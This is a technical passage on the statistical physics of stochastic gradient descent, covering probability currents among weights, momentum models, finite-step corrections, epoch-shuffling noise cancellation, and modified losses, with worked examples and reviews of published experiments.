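For the entropy production, use v = −QUw with Q₁₂ = −1/4. Averaging wwᵀ gives S = TU⁻¹, so the temperature cancels and the rate is tr(QᵀC⁻¹QU). Multiplying out gives QᵀC⁻¹Q = C/12. The trace of CU equals the trace of H, which is 4, because CU and H differ only by QU, whose trace is zero. The entropy production is therefore 4/12 = 1/3 per unit of time. For any two directions whose noise has correlation r, the same steps give

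[r²/(1 − r²)] (h₁ − h₂)²/(h₁ + h₂).

The speed of rotation comes from the flow matrix found earlier, CU − H = (1/13)(−3, 12; −4, 3). Its trace is zero and its determinant is 39/169 = 3/13, so its eigenvalues are ±i√(3/13). The average flow therefore turns at about 0.48 radians per unit of time and completes a lap in 2π/0.48 ≈ 13.1 units.

The table compares this bowl with the same bowl under isotropic noise, C = I.

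| Quantity | Isotropic noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation of w₁ | e^(−τ) | e^(−τ) |
| Autocorrelation of w₂ | e^(−3τ) | e^(−3τ) |
| Long-run mean squared distance from the starting point | 8T/3 | 8T/3 |
| Correlation of w₁ with w₂ at 0.55 earlier | 0 | 0.25 |
| Correlation of w₂ with w₁ at 0.55 earlier | 0 | 0.083 |
| Area swept per unit of time | 0 | −T/4 |
| Entropy production per unit of time | 0 | 1/3 |

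### Why the loop is invisible in a single path

A displacement of w₁ fades in about 1 unit of time and a displacement of w₂ in about 1/3 of a unit, so the weights' earlier position stops affecting them within about a thirteenth of a lap.

The noise is also much larger than the flow at each step. The root-mean-square speed of the flow is √(4T/13) ≈ 0.55√T. With a learning rate η of 0.1, one step lasts 0.1 units of time, so the flow moves the weights by about 0.055√T. The random part of the step has a typical size of √(0.4T) ≈ 0.63√T, which is 11 times as large. On about 45 per cent of steps, σ is negative, meaning that the weights moved against the circulation.

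Summing the area over enough steps can still reveal the loop. After a time t, the mean area is −0.25Tt and its standard deviation is about 0.64T√t. The two are equal in magnitude at t = 6.5, which is half a lap. At t = 58.5, or 585 steps with η = 0.1, the mean is three standard deviations from zero. A plot of those 585 steps would look like a shapeless cloud, but the area test would already give fairly strong evidence of a current.

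### What spectra and long correlations miss

As noted earlier, the autocorrelation of a single weight can't be used to tell the direction of time. Neither can its frequency spectrum, which contains the same information. In the table, each weight's autocorrelation is the same with and without the current. Both spectra are highest at zero frequency, so neither has a peak at the rotation frequency.

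A spectral peak can also appear without a current. For a single weight with ηh = 1.5, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5 and adds fresh noise, so the weight keeps overshooting and its spectrum peaks at a period of two steps. With Gaussian noise this process is exactly reversible, and a single weight cannot move in loops. Momentum produces peaks at lower frequencies in much the same way. The long correlations in the 2017 experiment are no better as evidence of a current.

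The shape of the stationary distribution is not enough to tell whether SGD keeps moving in loops, either. Adhikari and colleagues show this with their "earthquake model", which shifts the whole loss landscape by a small random amount at each step before taking the gradient. The noise covariance is then proportional to H², which commutes with H, so there is no current. Yet the weights vary most along the steepest directions, the opposite of what exp(−L/T) predicts. When they trained a small network this way, the distribution looked much like that of ordinary SGD.

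### A second-order model of momentum

Most practical training uses momentum, which gives the weights a velocity as well as a position. Kunin and colleagues built a continuous model of this and compared it with large image classifiers. With momentum m and weight decay λ, we can write the update as

(wₖ₊₁ − wₖ)/η − m(wₖ − wₖ₋₁)/η + λwₖ = −gₖ.

The first fraction is approximately ẇ + (η/2)ẅ, where dots mean time derivatives, and the second is approximately ẇ − (η/2)ẅ. Substituting both gives

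(η/2)(1 + m) ẅ + (1 − m) ẇ + λw = −∇L + noise.

This equation describes a particle with mass η(1 + m)/2 and friction 1 − m, moving on the regularised loss under random forces. The mass is still η/2 when m = 0 because it also accounts for the finite step size.

For linear regression the loss is exactly quadratic, and the model splits into one damped oscillator for each eigenvector of H. Kunin and colleagues solve for the mean and covariance at all times, from the first step to stationarity. Whether direction i oscillates depends on its damping ratio,

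ζᵢ = (1 − m)/√(2η(1 + m)(hᵢ + λ)).

Motion along the direction overshoots the minimum and swings back if this value is below 1, and returns slowly without oscillating if it is above 1. With m = 0.9 and η = 0.0001, the default values in their later experiments, motion oscillates only along directions with curvature above about 26. They trained a linear network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and tracked the position and velocity along the sharpest direction. The predicted mean matched the measured path almost perfectly. This supports the second-order model of the approach to the minimum, where oscillations die away, but doesn't test whether a persistent current exists.

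To write down the stationary state, they assume that C is constant and commutes with H. The density is then exp(−B(1 − m²)Ψ), up to a constant factor, with the modified loss

Ψ(w, v) = (w − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(H + λI)(w − μ)/(η(1 + m)) + ½ vᵀC⁻¹v.

Here μ is the minimum of the regularised loss and v is now the velocity of the weights. The first term gives a position covariance of T C(H + λI)⁻¹/(1 − m), where the factor 1/(1 − m), given earlier for momentum, widens the distribution without changing its shape. If C is also proportional to H and weight decay is negligible, the first term is equally steep in all directions with positive curvature, as in the earlier bowl with C = H. The second term then limits the velocity most in the flat directions.

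### The ImageNet experiments

Kunin and colleagues tested these predictions by continuing to train ResNet-18, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. They estimated the 30 directions of sharpest curvature and projected the path of the weights onto the first and the thirtieth. The path spread about equally along both. The curvatures differ by a factor of about 6, so a distribution governed by the training loss would have been about √6 ≈ 2.4 times as wide along the flatter direction. The velocities were larger along the sharper direction, as the modified loss predicts. Both comparisons were made by eye on one pair of directions, but they are consistent with noise that follows the curvature.

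Another prediction is that the mean squared length of a step equals η² tr(C)/(B(1 − m²)). The researchers fitted tr(C) once, then varied the learning rate η, the batch size B and the momentum m, and the formula closely matched the measured values. The match shows that the total noise, tr(C), stayed nearly constant and dominated the steps. The researchers took it as strong evidence that the weights had stayed in one quadratic basin, but the formula doesn't require a basin. With momentum, the velocity is a sum of past gradients multiplied by 1, m, m² and so on, and independent noise in those gradients gives the factor 1/(1 − m²) on any landscape.

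The distance kept growing after the networks' performance had converged, following the power law described earlier, in which the squared distance after k steps is proportional to kᶜ. Ordinary Brownian motion has c = 1, and diffusion with any other exponent is called anomalous. In the experiments, the learning rate, batch size and momentum could each change the exponent, and a larger learning rate made the distance grow more slowly. Kunin and colleagues explain this through the damping ratio, arguing that a larger learning rate makes more directions oscillate, so later steps partly undo earlier ones.

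The growth is a poor guide to circulation. For plain SGD in a stationary bowl, the mean squared distance covered in a time τ is

Σᵢ 2Sᵢᵢ(1 − e^(−hᵢτ)), with Sᵢᵢ = T Cᵢᵢ/hᵢ.

The sum does not include the off-diagonal entries of C, which produce the current. It levels off once τ exceeds the slowest relaxation time, so continued growth means that some directions haven't settled. If the noise follows the curvature and a network has very many small curvatures, their contributions can add up to a power law with an exponent below 1 over a long stretch of training, even without a current.

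An exponent is above 1 only if steps keep going in the same direction. Kunin and colleagues attribute such exponents to velocities that stay positively correlated over long lags in strongly damped directions. But in a stationary bowl, these correlations must turn negative at some lag, or the distance would grow without limit. If an exponent stays above 1 for thousands of steps, slow downhill drift is a more likely cause.

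### Oscillation between position and velocity

The remaining ImageNet test looked for rotation directly. Kunin and colleagues plotted the position along one curvature direction against the velocity along the same direction, and saw noisy clockwise rotations. The dominant frequencies differed between the sharpest direction and the thirtieth, as the model predicts. They describe the stationary state as one of broken detailed balance, with a current

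J = (v, −2(H + λI)(w − μ)/(η(1 + m))) p.

This current is real, but every oscillator has one, even at thermal equilibrium. For example, collisions with air molecules keep a pendulum swinging slightly in still air. A positive velocity raises its position, and a positive position then lowers its velocity, so the plot of velocity against position rotates clockwise. Playing a film of the pendulum backwards reverses both the order of events and the velocity. These two changes cancel, so the reversed film still shows a clockwise rotation and looks just like the original. For a system with velocities, detailed balance therefore means that the current is zero after subtracting the part produced by frictionless motion.

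The model of Kunin and colleagues passes that test. Along each direction, friction slows the velocity at a rate that exactly balances the spread caused by the noise. Because H and C share their axes, the directions do not affect one another. All the matrices then commute, Gᵢⱼ(τ) equals Gⱼᵢ(τ) for all pairs of weights, and the mean area swept in any plane of two weights is zero. The observed rotations show that momentum makes the weights oscillate along the sharp directions, but they are not evidence that the weights themselves move in loops.

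Kunin and colleagues do reject limit cycles because, as in the earlier example with four weights, rotations at unrelated frequencies do not bring a path back to its start.

Momentum does affect loops among the weights when the noise in different directions is correlated. Solving the second-order model for two directions without assuming that H and C commute gives the area swept per unit of time:

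T Cᵢⱼ(hᵢ − hⱼ) / [(1 − m)²(hᵢ + hⱼ) + η(1 + m)(hᵢ − hⱼ)²/4].

This is zero for any m if the noise is uncorrelated or the curvatures are equal, so momentum cannot create a loop where plain SGD has none, but it can enlarge an existing one. In the example bowl with η = 0.1, raising m from 0 to 0.9 multiplies the area per step by about 18 (the discrete update gives about 16). The variance of the weights rises only about tenfold, so the loop turns faster relative to its size.

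### Direct measurements in two small networks

Adhikari and colleagues measured circulation among the weights of two networks trained by SGD without momentum. The first has 7 weights, including those of two hidden neurons, and fits 200 noisy points from a bell-shaped curve. It was trained with batches of 10 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, which is tiny because the loss is 50 times the summed squared error. The second has 490 weights and no hidden layer. It classifies 60,000 handwritten digits, shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, and was trained with batches of 100 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

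Their theory is the quadratic one, with H and C fixed at their values at the minimum. It predicts that the mean area swept per step in the plane of weights i and j is ½η(HS − SH)ᵢⱼ, which is −ηT/4 for the worked bowl, as before. They ran the simulations for 10 to 100 million steps and compared every entry of the predicted and measured matrices, which for the larger network covered 120,295 covariances and 119,805 planes of rotation. Theory and simulation agreed closely in both networks, and the circulation was not zero.

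They also cut the runs into stretches of one to three steps and computed the entropy production σ of each. The mean σ was positive, grew with the length of the stretch and matched the theoretical rate. Under the detailed fluctuation theorem, from the physics of small systems, a stretch with entropy production −σ is e^(−σ) times as likely as one with +σ. The results for the 7-weight network agreed with this within the error bars. The theorem also implies that e^(−σ) averages exactly 1. The measured average was within 0.02 per cent of 1 for the small network and within 2 per cent for the digit classifier.

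In the worked bowl at η = 0.1, σ has a mean of about 0.033 per step and a standard deviation of about 0.26. Rare, strongly negative values of σ keep the average of e^(−σ) at 1 despite the positive mean. A run with no current also passes this check, because its σ is always zero. The positive mean and the swept areas are therefore the evidence for a current. The fluctuation theorems are used to test whether the assumed noise and flow describe the run.

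Like the 2017 paper, Adhikari and colleagues infer a current from anisotropic noise alone. This inference fails in the bowl with C = H, where the noise is anisotropic but there is no current. Their simulation results don't depend on the inference, because they measured the areas directly.

Both networks suit the theory. The regression network stays near a single minimum at a very small learning rate, and the digit classifier is linear with a squared-error loss, so its loss is exactly quadratic. Neither has more weights than training examples. In a network that does, C has no inverse, so the formula for σ fails, though the area test still works.

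### Looking for currents in larger networks

A more recent test uses curvature. Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, considers two consecutive states of the weights, w and w′, and defines

A = (w′ − w)ᵀ[H(w′) − H(w)](w′ − w).

One test averages the change in curvature along a step, multiplied by the squared length of the step. Swapping the states before and after the step reverses the sign of this product, so a nonzero average shows that the order of events matters. The test doesn't require inverting C or assuming a quadratic loss. Itin found this asymmetry over finite stretches of training in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

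The asymmetry alone is not evidence of loops, because a run that drifts steadily toward flatter regions also has a nonzero average of A, and Itin does not assume that the networks had reached a stationary state. The test can also miss a current. In a quadratic bowl, H is constant and A is always zero, even in the worked example, where the weights do circulate. For quadratic bowls, Itin uses the difference between the lagged covariances, the first of the three tests above, and proves that for discrete SGD with Gaussian noise this difference is zero if and only if the curvature and noise matrices commute.

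Itin also identifies a source of circulation that does not require correlated noise. If a normalisation layer follows a group of weights, rescaling the group leaves the network's output unchanged, and the effective learning rate for the group's direction is η divided by the group's squared length. Two groups of different lengths therefore train at different effective rates. If the loss couples them, a current generally arises even when their noises are independent. In the simplest case, with one direction in each group, the current disappears only if the effective rate times the noise variance is the same for both.

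Entropy production is harder to interpret in a real training run. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (Ziyin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that SGD on a finite dataset can move from given weights to only finitely many places, and that the reverse of a step often has zero probability. The logarithm of the ratio of forward to reverse probability is then infinite. Finite steps also make training irreversible even without noise, because a step followed by another with the sign of η reversed does not return exactly to the start. The value of 1/3 therefore applies to the continuous model, and entropy production computed for the discrete updates may have nothing to do with circulation.

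Estimating the flow from data adds another risk, because random errors in the estimate also look like a flow. *Localizing entropy production along non-equilibrium trajectories* (2025) trains a neural network to infer the driving force from sampled paths of a general random process. The network overfits late in training, and the method chooses a final estimate that generalizes beyond the data used to fit it.

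The noise that Zhang and colleagues measured in an image classifier gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. The correlation between different curvature directions averaged 0.066. Two directions with this correlation and curvatures of 1 and 3 would have an entropy production of about 0.0044 per unit of time, roughly 1/76 of that in the worked bowl. The mean swept area would equal its standard deviation after about 460 units of time. Reaching three standard deviations would take about 4,100 units, or 41,000 steps at η = 0.1, and the distribution of the weights would have to stay stationary throughout. Directions with closer curvatures would take longer.

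When the correlations are weak, the entropy production across many directions is approximately the sum over all pairs of directions. The ten sharpest directions form 45 pairs. If every pair resembled the one above, the total would be about 0.2 per unit of time, not far below the rate for the worked bowl. Each loop would still be very hard to detect. An entropy production rate for a whole network is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how many directions it covers.

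Some authors expect currents to help training explore. Huang and Deng, citing Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), mention the argument that currents keep the weights from getting stuck in isolated regions. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) predicts that the flow will destabilise local attractors and favour moves between states. In the worked bowl example, the benefit is small. Removing the rotation while keeping the same noise and stationary distribution changes the pull to −CUw, whose slowest relaxation rate is 0.89. With the rotation, the slowest rate is 1, so the influence of the starting point decays about 12 per cent faster.

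## Correcting for finite step size and the order of the batches

The calculations so far treat SGD as continuous motion and each batch as independent of earlier ones. The continuous approximation requires η times the sharpest curvature to be small, which it often isn't in practice. Batches within a pass also aren't independent, because most training code shuffles the dataset and goes through it without repeats. Large steps change the spread of the weights mainly along sharply curved directions, while the order of the batches changes it mainly along flat ones.

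### The term that continuous time leaves out

Take one weight and follow the average of a smooth function f over many copies of the network. A step moves the weight from w to w − ηg, where the minibatch gradient g has mean L′ and variance D = C/B. Expanding in η gives

f(w − ηg) = f − ηg f′ + ½η²g² f″ − …

The average of g² is the variance plus the squared mean, D + (L′)². Averaging over batches and copies, and integrating by parts as for the Fokker–Planck equation, gives the density after one more step:

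pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + η(L′pₖ)′ + ½η²[(D + (L′)²)pₖ]″ + terms of order η³.

Ignashin and colleagues derive this equation for any number of weights, with C/B in place of D and the matrix ∇L∇Lᵀ in place of (L′)². The diffusion term in the usual model contains only the noise covariance. It omits (L′)² because the downhill motion in a very short time dt is L′dt, whose square is negligible. In a real step, the square is η²(L′)², which is of the same order in η as the noise term.

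The term is missing because the approximation treats time as continuous, not because it treats the noise as Gaussian. A discrete update with Gaussian kicks of covariance C/B has the same mean and mean square as SGD, so its density equation contains the same term. Ignashin and colleagues present the missing term as a reason not to think of SGD as Brownian motion, but they leave it out in their appendix when they expand such a discrete update.

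### A variance that becomes infinite

The effect is easy to compute for one weight if each batch has its own quadratic loss, with slope G at w = 0 and curvature K. Let G have mean zero and variance D₀, and let K have mean h and variance Γ. One step gives w′ = (1 − ηK)w − ηG. If G and K are independent, squaring and averaging shows how the variance S changes:

S′ = [(1 − ηh)² + η²Γ] S + η²D₀.

If the bracket is below 1, S settles at

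S = ηD₀/(2h − ηh² − ηΓ).

The continuous model gives ηD₀/(2h − ηΓ), without the term ηh². For h = 1, D₀ = 1 and η = 0.5, the results are:

| Variance of the curvature, Γ | Bracket | True variance | Continuous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 3.5 | 1.125 | infinite | 2 |

With Γ = 3.5, the variance eventually doubles about every six steps, but a typical run does not escape to infinity. When G and K are Gaussian, as Ignashin and colleagues assume, the geometric average of |1 − ηK| is about 0.57, so a typical displacement shrinks by almost half at each step. The weight still has a stationary distribution, but rare batches with extreme curvature give it such heavy tails that its variance is infinite. The implicit potential Φ also exists, although no Gaussian formula describes it.

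### Exact results for linear regression

With many weights, displacement along one direction can increase the noise in all the others. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, calculate this effect for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, an unlimited supply of examples and random errors of variance σ² in the targets. Their formula for plain SGD, along a direction of curvature hᵢ, simplifies to

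Sᵢᵢ = (ησ²/B) / {(1 − R/B)[2 − η(1 + 1/B)hᵢ]},

where R is the sum of ηhⱼ/[2 − η(1 + 1/B)hⱼ] over all directions j.

Suppose there are 100 weights, each with curvature 1, with η = 0.1 and B = 10. For very small steps the variance would be ησ²/(2B) = 0.005σ². The square bracket raises this by 6 per cent. The other factor more than doubles it because R/B is 0.53, which brings the exact variance to 0.0112σ². With a batch size of 5, R/B exceeds 1 and no finite variance exists, although full-batch gradient descent would be stable by a wide margin at this learning rate.

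Most of this increase occurs because the gradient noise grows as the weights move away from the solution, not because the step size is finite. A continuous model that lets C vary with the weights would therefore capture most of it.

Ziyin and colleagues also use an exact covariance equation for discrete steps with momentum m. When the noise and the curvature share axes, the variance for constant noise is

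Sᵢᵢ = ηCᵢᵢ / {B(1 − m)hᵢ[2 − ηhᵢ/(1 + m)]}.

Momentum widens the distribution, reduces the finite-step correction, and raises the stability limit from ηh = 2 to ηh = 2(1 + m).

### Measured variances in a small language model

Ignashin and colleagues tested their predictions on NanoGPT, a small transformer language model with 6.6 million weights. They trained it by SGD on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, until the validation loss stopped improving, and then took 100 full-batch steps to get closer to a critical point. From there they started 50 independent runs at each of the learning rates 0.001, 0.005 and 0.010. They drew the batches with replacement and measured the variance across runs along the 20 directions of sharpest curvature.

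The variances levelled off at roughly the same value in all 20 directions, and that value grew roughly in proportion to η. Noise proportional to curvature would explain both results. If the minibatch covariance is γH for some constant γ, the small-step variance ηD/(2h) becomes ηγ/2 in every direction, as in the earlier bowl with C = H.

Ignashin and colleagues suggest a simple explanation for this proportionality. Suppose the loss on an example depends on the weights only through the dot product b·w, where the vector b differs between examples. The gradient of that loss is then a multiple of b, and the Hessian is a multiple of bbᵀ. If each multiple is the same for all examples and the average gradient is zero, the noise covariance is exactly proportional to the Hessian. The multiples differ between real examples, so the proportionality is at best approximate.

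The 20 curvatures ranged from 46.5 to 55.8. Noise of equal strength in all directions would have made the variance fall by just 17 per cent across that range, so finding nearly equal variances is weak evidence that the noise scales with the curvature.

The experiment is better evidence for the finite-step correction. The researchers fitted γ at η = 0.001, where the correction is small, and used the same value at the other learning rates. At η = 0.010, ηh is about 0.5, so the discrete formula gives a variance about a third larger than the continuous model's ηγ/2. The continuous model underestimated the measured variance by about 23 per cent at that rate, but the discrete formula's predictions were within the 90 per cent confidence intervals at all three rates.

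### Nearly flat directions

Noise with covariance γH gives every direction with positive curvature the same final variance, but flatter directions approach it more slowly. If all runs start at the same point, then early in training the variance after n steps is about γη²hn in a direction with curvature h, so it is smaller in flatter directions.

Ignashin and colleagues observed such growth in an image classifier with 386 weights and a language model with about 960, both small enough for them to compute the full Hessian. In the image classifier, curvature was near zero or slightly negative in most directions. They ran 1,000 copies from one reference point. The variance along these directions was still growing when the runs ended, but it had levelled off along the sharp ones. The weight covariance was close to diagonal in the directions of curvature, as expected if the noise and curvature matrices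 nearly commute.

The variance along nearly flat directions had not settled during the runs, but this does not establish their conclusion that these directions have no stationary distribution. Any positive curvature would eventually confine the weights if it stayed constant, whereas along a direction of negative curvature the gradient itself pushes the copies apart. The larger NanoGPT experiment does not resolve the question because it covered only the sharpest directions.

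### Why weights vary less in flat directions

The growth of variance with time is one explanation for a result that puzzled earlier researchers. In *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020; journal version 2021), Feng and Tu trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and recorded 2,500 of its weights for ten passes through the data. They used principal component analysis to find perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the weights varied along them, and measured how flat the loss was along each one.

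Their flatness measure F is the width of the region in which the loss stays below e ≈ 2.72 times its value at the solution. The variance of the weights was roughly proportional to F⁻⁴, so the weights varied less where the loss was flatter. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) calls this counter-intuitive, because a particle at a fixed temperature moves further where the energy is flatter. Near the solution the curvature is proportional to F⁻², so the measured variance grew roughly as the square of the curvature.

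Feng and Tu explain the relation through differences between batches. Each batch has its own loss surface, which pulls the weights toward a different minimum. These pulls are weaker in flatter directions, so the weights diffuse more slowly there. The calculation assumes the weights have had too little time to relax and predicts a variance proportional to F⁻², not the observed F⁻⁴. Ignashin and colleagues give essentially the same explanation: the distribution looks narrow in flat directions because the weights have not finished spreading along them. Their formula also predicts F⁻².

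Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found an explanation that holds even after the weights have finished spreading out. An epoch with M equal batches uses every example once. If the weights barely move during the epoch, the M batch gradients average to the full gradient, so their errors add up to zero. An error in one direction therefore makes the remaining errors slightly more likely to point the other way, and any two errors in the same epoch have a correlation of −1/(M − 1).

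With a thousand batches this is only about −0.001, but the effect accumulates. In a direction too flat to pull the weight back, independent kicks would give a variance of η²Dk after k steps. With shuffled batches the variance is

η²D k(M − k)/(M − 1).

It rises until the middle of the epoch and returns to zero at the end, when the kicks have cancelled. Its average over the epoch is about η²DM/6. If the direction is curved enough to pull the weight back well within one epoch, the cancellation comes too late to matter, and the variance is ηD/(2h) as before. The two formulas agree at

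h = 3/(ηM).

Kühn and Rosenow derive this crossover exactly for a quadratic loss, with an additional factor 1 − m for momentum. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, the variance is constant above the crossover and proportional to the curvature below it.

They tested the theory on a convolutional network with about 137,000 weights, trained on small colour photographs with a momentum of 0.9. After the main training, they recorded 20 epochs of 1,000 batches at a learning rate of 0.0007 and projected the weights onto the 5,000 sharpest directions. They subtracted the average drift because the weights were still drifting almost linearly. The noise had the predicted anticorrelation. Below the crossover curvature of about 0.43, the variance grew as the curvature to the power 1.08, close to the predicted power of 1.

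The cancellation also reduces the mean excess loss. Kühn and Rosenow calculated that, across the 5,000 directions, their predicted variances give 62 per cent less excess loss than equal variance in all directions would. The earlier formula (T/2) tr(C) assumes independent batches, so it overestimates the excess loss when training reshuffles the data.

They also show that principal component analysis can exaggerate the relation found by Feng and Tu. A finite record varies more in some directions by chance, and the method picks out those directions. In a simulation of 2,500 weights with equal curvature and noise in every direction, it made the variance look strongly unequal. In one layer of the trained network, the variance was proportional to the curvature to the power 1.02 when measured along the Hessian's eigenvectors, and to the power 1.54 when measured along principal components. In terms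 of F, this changes the exponent from about −2 to about −3, which accounts for only part of the difference from −4.

### What would decide between the explanations

The explanations predict different changes when we record the same network under different conditions:

| Cause of the smaller variance in flat directions | Draw examples with replacement | Record for longer | Measure along Hessian directions |
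|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading has not finished | Remains | Shrinks | Remains |
| Kicks cancel within each epoch | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Principal components exaggerate it | Remains | Shrinks | Disappears |

Changing the dataset size would be another test. If cancellation is responsible, doubling the number of examples at a fixed learning rate and batch size should halve the curvature at the crossover, because it doubles M.

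The available evidence supports cancellation when training reshuffles the data. When Kühn and Rosenow drew examples with replacement, the anticorrelations vanished and the results changed considerably. Ignashin and colleagues found that sampling without replacement in their 386-weight network strongly reduced the variance between runs but hardly changed the average path. Adhikari and colleagues also found that the shape of the stationary distribution depends on the sampling method.

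Unfinished spreading does not explain most of the reduction that Kühn and Rosenow measured. With their learning rate and momentum, a displacement along a direction with curvature 0.05 fades in about 2,900 steps, well within their record of 20,000. Their theory still predicts a large reduction there, because 0.05 is far below the crossover at 0.43. Near the lowest curvature they measured, about 0.005, a displacement takes about 29,000 steps to fade, so unfinished spreading could also contribute.

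The same comparison applies to Feng and Tu, who used a learning rate of 0.1 and recorded about 12,000 steps, with 1,200 batches per epoch. If they reshuffled the data, cancellation would reduce the variance at curvatures below about 0.025, while unfinished spreading would matter only below about 0.0004. Cancellation therefore probably explains more of their result, although none of these mechanisms predicts the full F⁻⁴ scaling.

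Sampling without replacement also limits the conclusion that nearly flat directions keep spreading. Ignashin and colleagues assume independent batches in their theory and drew examples with replacement in the NanoGPT runs. In ordinary training, most of the noise along a flat direction cancels by the end of each epoch, so any continued movement there must come largely from drift or from changes in the noise as the weights move.

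### The modified loss for full-batch steps

Finite steps also change the average path of the weights. Backward error analysis, a method from numerical mathematics, describes this change by finding a smooth downhill flow that passes through nearly the same points as the discrete steps. The function that this flow descends is called the modified loss.

Start with full-batch gradient descent, where one step moves the weights by −η∇L. A smooth flow on L, followed for a time η, moves them by

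−η∇L + ½η²H∇L + terms of order η³.

The second term is there because the gradient changes along the way, whereas a discrete step uses the gradient at its starting point throughout. For the flow to match the step, the modified loss must have gradient ∇L + ½ηH∇L. Since H∇L = ½∇|∇L|², the modified loss is

L + (η/4)|∇L|².

The additional term penalises steep slopes. It is zero wherever ∇L = 0, so it does not move the minima of the loss, though it makes the slopes around them steeper.

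The same correction explains part of the (∇L)² term in the discrete density equation. Over one time step, the continuous equation also produces some terms of order η². Without noise, subtracting these from the discrete equation's η² terms leaves exactly the extra drift down the gradient of (η/4)|∇L|².

### The modified loss for reshuffled batches

For shuffled batches we have to compare positions one epoch apart. Write L₁, …, L_M for the batch losses and Hₖ for their Hessians. The gradient at each step depends on where the earlier steps have left the weights. After one epoch, the total displacement is

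−η Σₖ ∇Lₖ + η² Σⱼ﹤ₖ Hₖ∇Lⱼ + terms of order η³,

with every gradient taken at the starting point. In a random order, each pair of batches comes up equally often either way round, so the average of the second sum is half the sum over all pairs with j ≠ k. Only the pairs with j = k are missing from what would otherwise be M²H∇L. Matching the average displacement to a smooth flow over a time Mη gives

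L + (η/4M) Σₖ |∇Lₖ|².

The penalty is now the average squared length of the batch gradients, not the squared length of their average. When the dataset is much larger than a batch, averaging over random ways of splitting it gives

L + (η/4)|∇L|² + (η/4B) tr(C).

The last term pushes the average path toward weights with less gradient noise. It arises because an example, once used, does not appear again during the epoch. If the batches are independent, as when we draw with replacement, the same calculation does not produce this term. The expression (η/4B) tr(C) also gave the mean excess loss in a quadratic bowl, but there it was an average over the positions of the weights, and here it is a penalty that varies with position.

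Expanding over a whole epoch requires ηMh to be small. For η = 0.1 and M = 1,000, the curvature h must be well below 0.01. The formula is therefore most reliable in the flat directions where cancellation reduces the variance.

### How the modified loss differs from Φ

The modified loss describes the average path over short times, while Φ describes how often the weights visit each place in the long run. Increasing the step size can change the two in opposite directions. Consider one weight with h = 1, constant noise C = 1, independent batches and η = 0.5. The loss has curvature 1, and the modified loss is steeper, with curvature h(1 + ηh/2) = 1.25. The exact stationary variance is T/[h(1 − ηh/2)], so Φ is flatter than the loss, with curvature h(1 − ηh/2) = 0.75.

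Each step halves the displacement, whereas a flow on the original loss would leave 61 per cent of it after the same time, so the average path returns faster. Each step also adds its noise in full, with no decay during the step, which widens the distribution. A continuous model therefore needs both a steeper loss and stronger noise to reproduce the average path and the variance together. Ignashin and colleagues propose a continuous equation that adds (∇L)² to the noise and leaves the drift unchanged. It gives the correct variance in this example, but the average displacement still shrinks too slowly.

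Full-batch descent has a modified loss, but without noise it settles at a point, so there is no smooth density from which to define Φ. With noise, the modified loss approaches L as η goes to zero, but Φ need not, as in the earlier bowl with C = H.

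## Working out what noise decides when many solutions have equal loss

In a large network, the weights with the lowest loss usually form a connected surface. The gradient is zero everywhere on this surface, so the loss cannot determine where on it training ends. The endpoint depends on the starting weights, weight decay and gradient noise.

Such surfaces arise partly because large networks have more weights than they need to fit their training data. Fitting N examples exactly, with one output each, imposes N equations on d weights, so if d is larger than N, the solutions generally form a surface of d − N dimensions. If a network with a million weights fits 50,000 images exactly, with ten outputs per image, it satisfies 500,000 equations, and the surface of solutions generally has 500,000 dimensions.

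Symmetry is another reason many solutions have equal loss. In a deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, we can multiply one layer by any invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse without changing the output. With 100 hidden units, this alone gives a 10,000-dimensional surface of equal loss at every value of the loss, not only the lowest.

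### Where the noise stops

When a network fits every example exactly, every batch gradient is zero at the solution, so there is no gradient noise and SGD stops. A distribution with all its probability at that point is stationary. So is a distribution with all its probability at any other point on the zero-loss surface, and so is any mixture of these distributions. There is therefore no single stationary distribution, and no smooth density from which to compute Φ.

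Noise still affects which of these points SGD can reach. Each batch multiplies a small displacement from a solution by a random factor 1 − ηK, where η is the learning rate and K is the curvature of that batch's loss. SGD settles at the solution only if the average of log |1 − ηK| is negative, so that the displacement shrinks over many steps. Solutions that are too sharp for the learning rate therefore repel the weights, even though their loss is zero.

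*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* derives the stationary distribution for a deep linear network that learns to imitate a fixed matrix, using fresh Gaussian inputs in every batch. The singular values of the fixed matrix measure how strongly it stretches its inputs along certain directions, and the network learns the largest ones first. If the layers stay balanced and the directions do not mix, the strength a that the network has learned for each singular value s follows its own one-dimensional equation.

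Without random errors in the targets, the pull toward s is qz and the variance of the noise is Qz², where z = |s − a| and q and Q are constants. The zero-current formula then gives a density proportional to z^(−2−2q/Q). The integral of this density near z = 0 is infinite at any temperature, so all the probability must be at a = s.

SGD concentrated there in the experiments, while the simulated process with anisotropic Gaussian noise stayed spread out. When the researchers repeated the simulation with finer time steps, the spread shrank, so they attribute it to the simulation's step size. This weakens the case that the continuous model itself fails.

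### What fresh label noise changes

Label noise means random errors in the targets. The errors must be redrawn each time SGD samples an example, because a large enough network can fit fixed errors exactly, and the gradient noise then vanishes again. With redrawn errors of variance σ², the gradient noise persists at a = s. The researchers find that a is then roughly Gaussian, with variance 2Tσ²s for two layers, and their experiments show a similar spread. However, they suspect that the distribution shrinks to a point in the long run.

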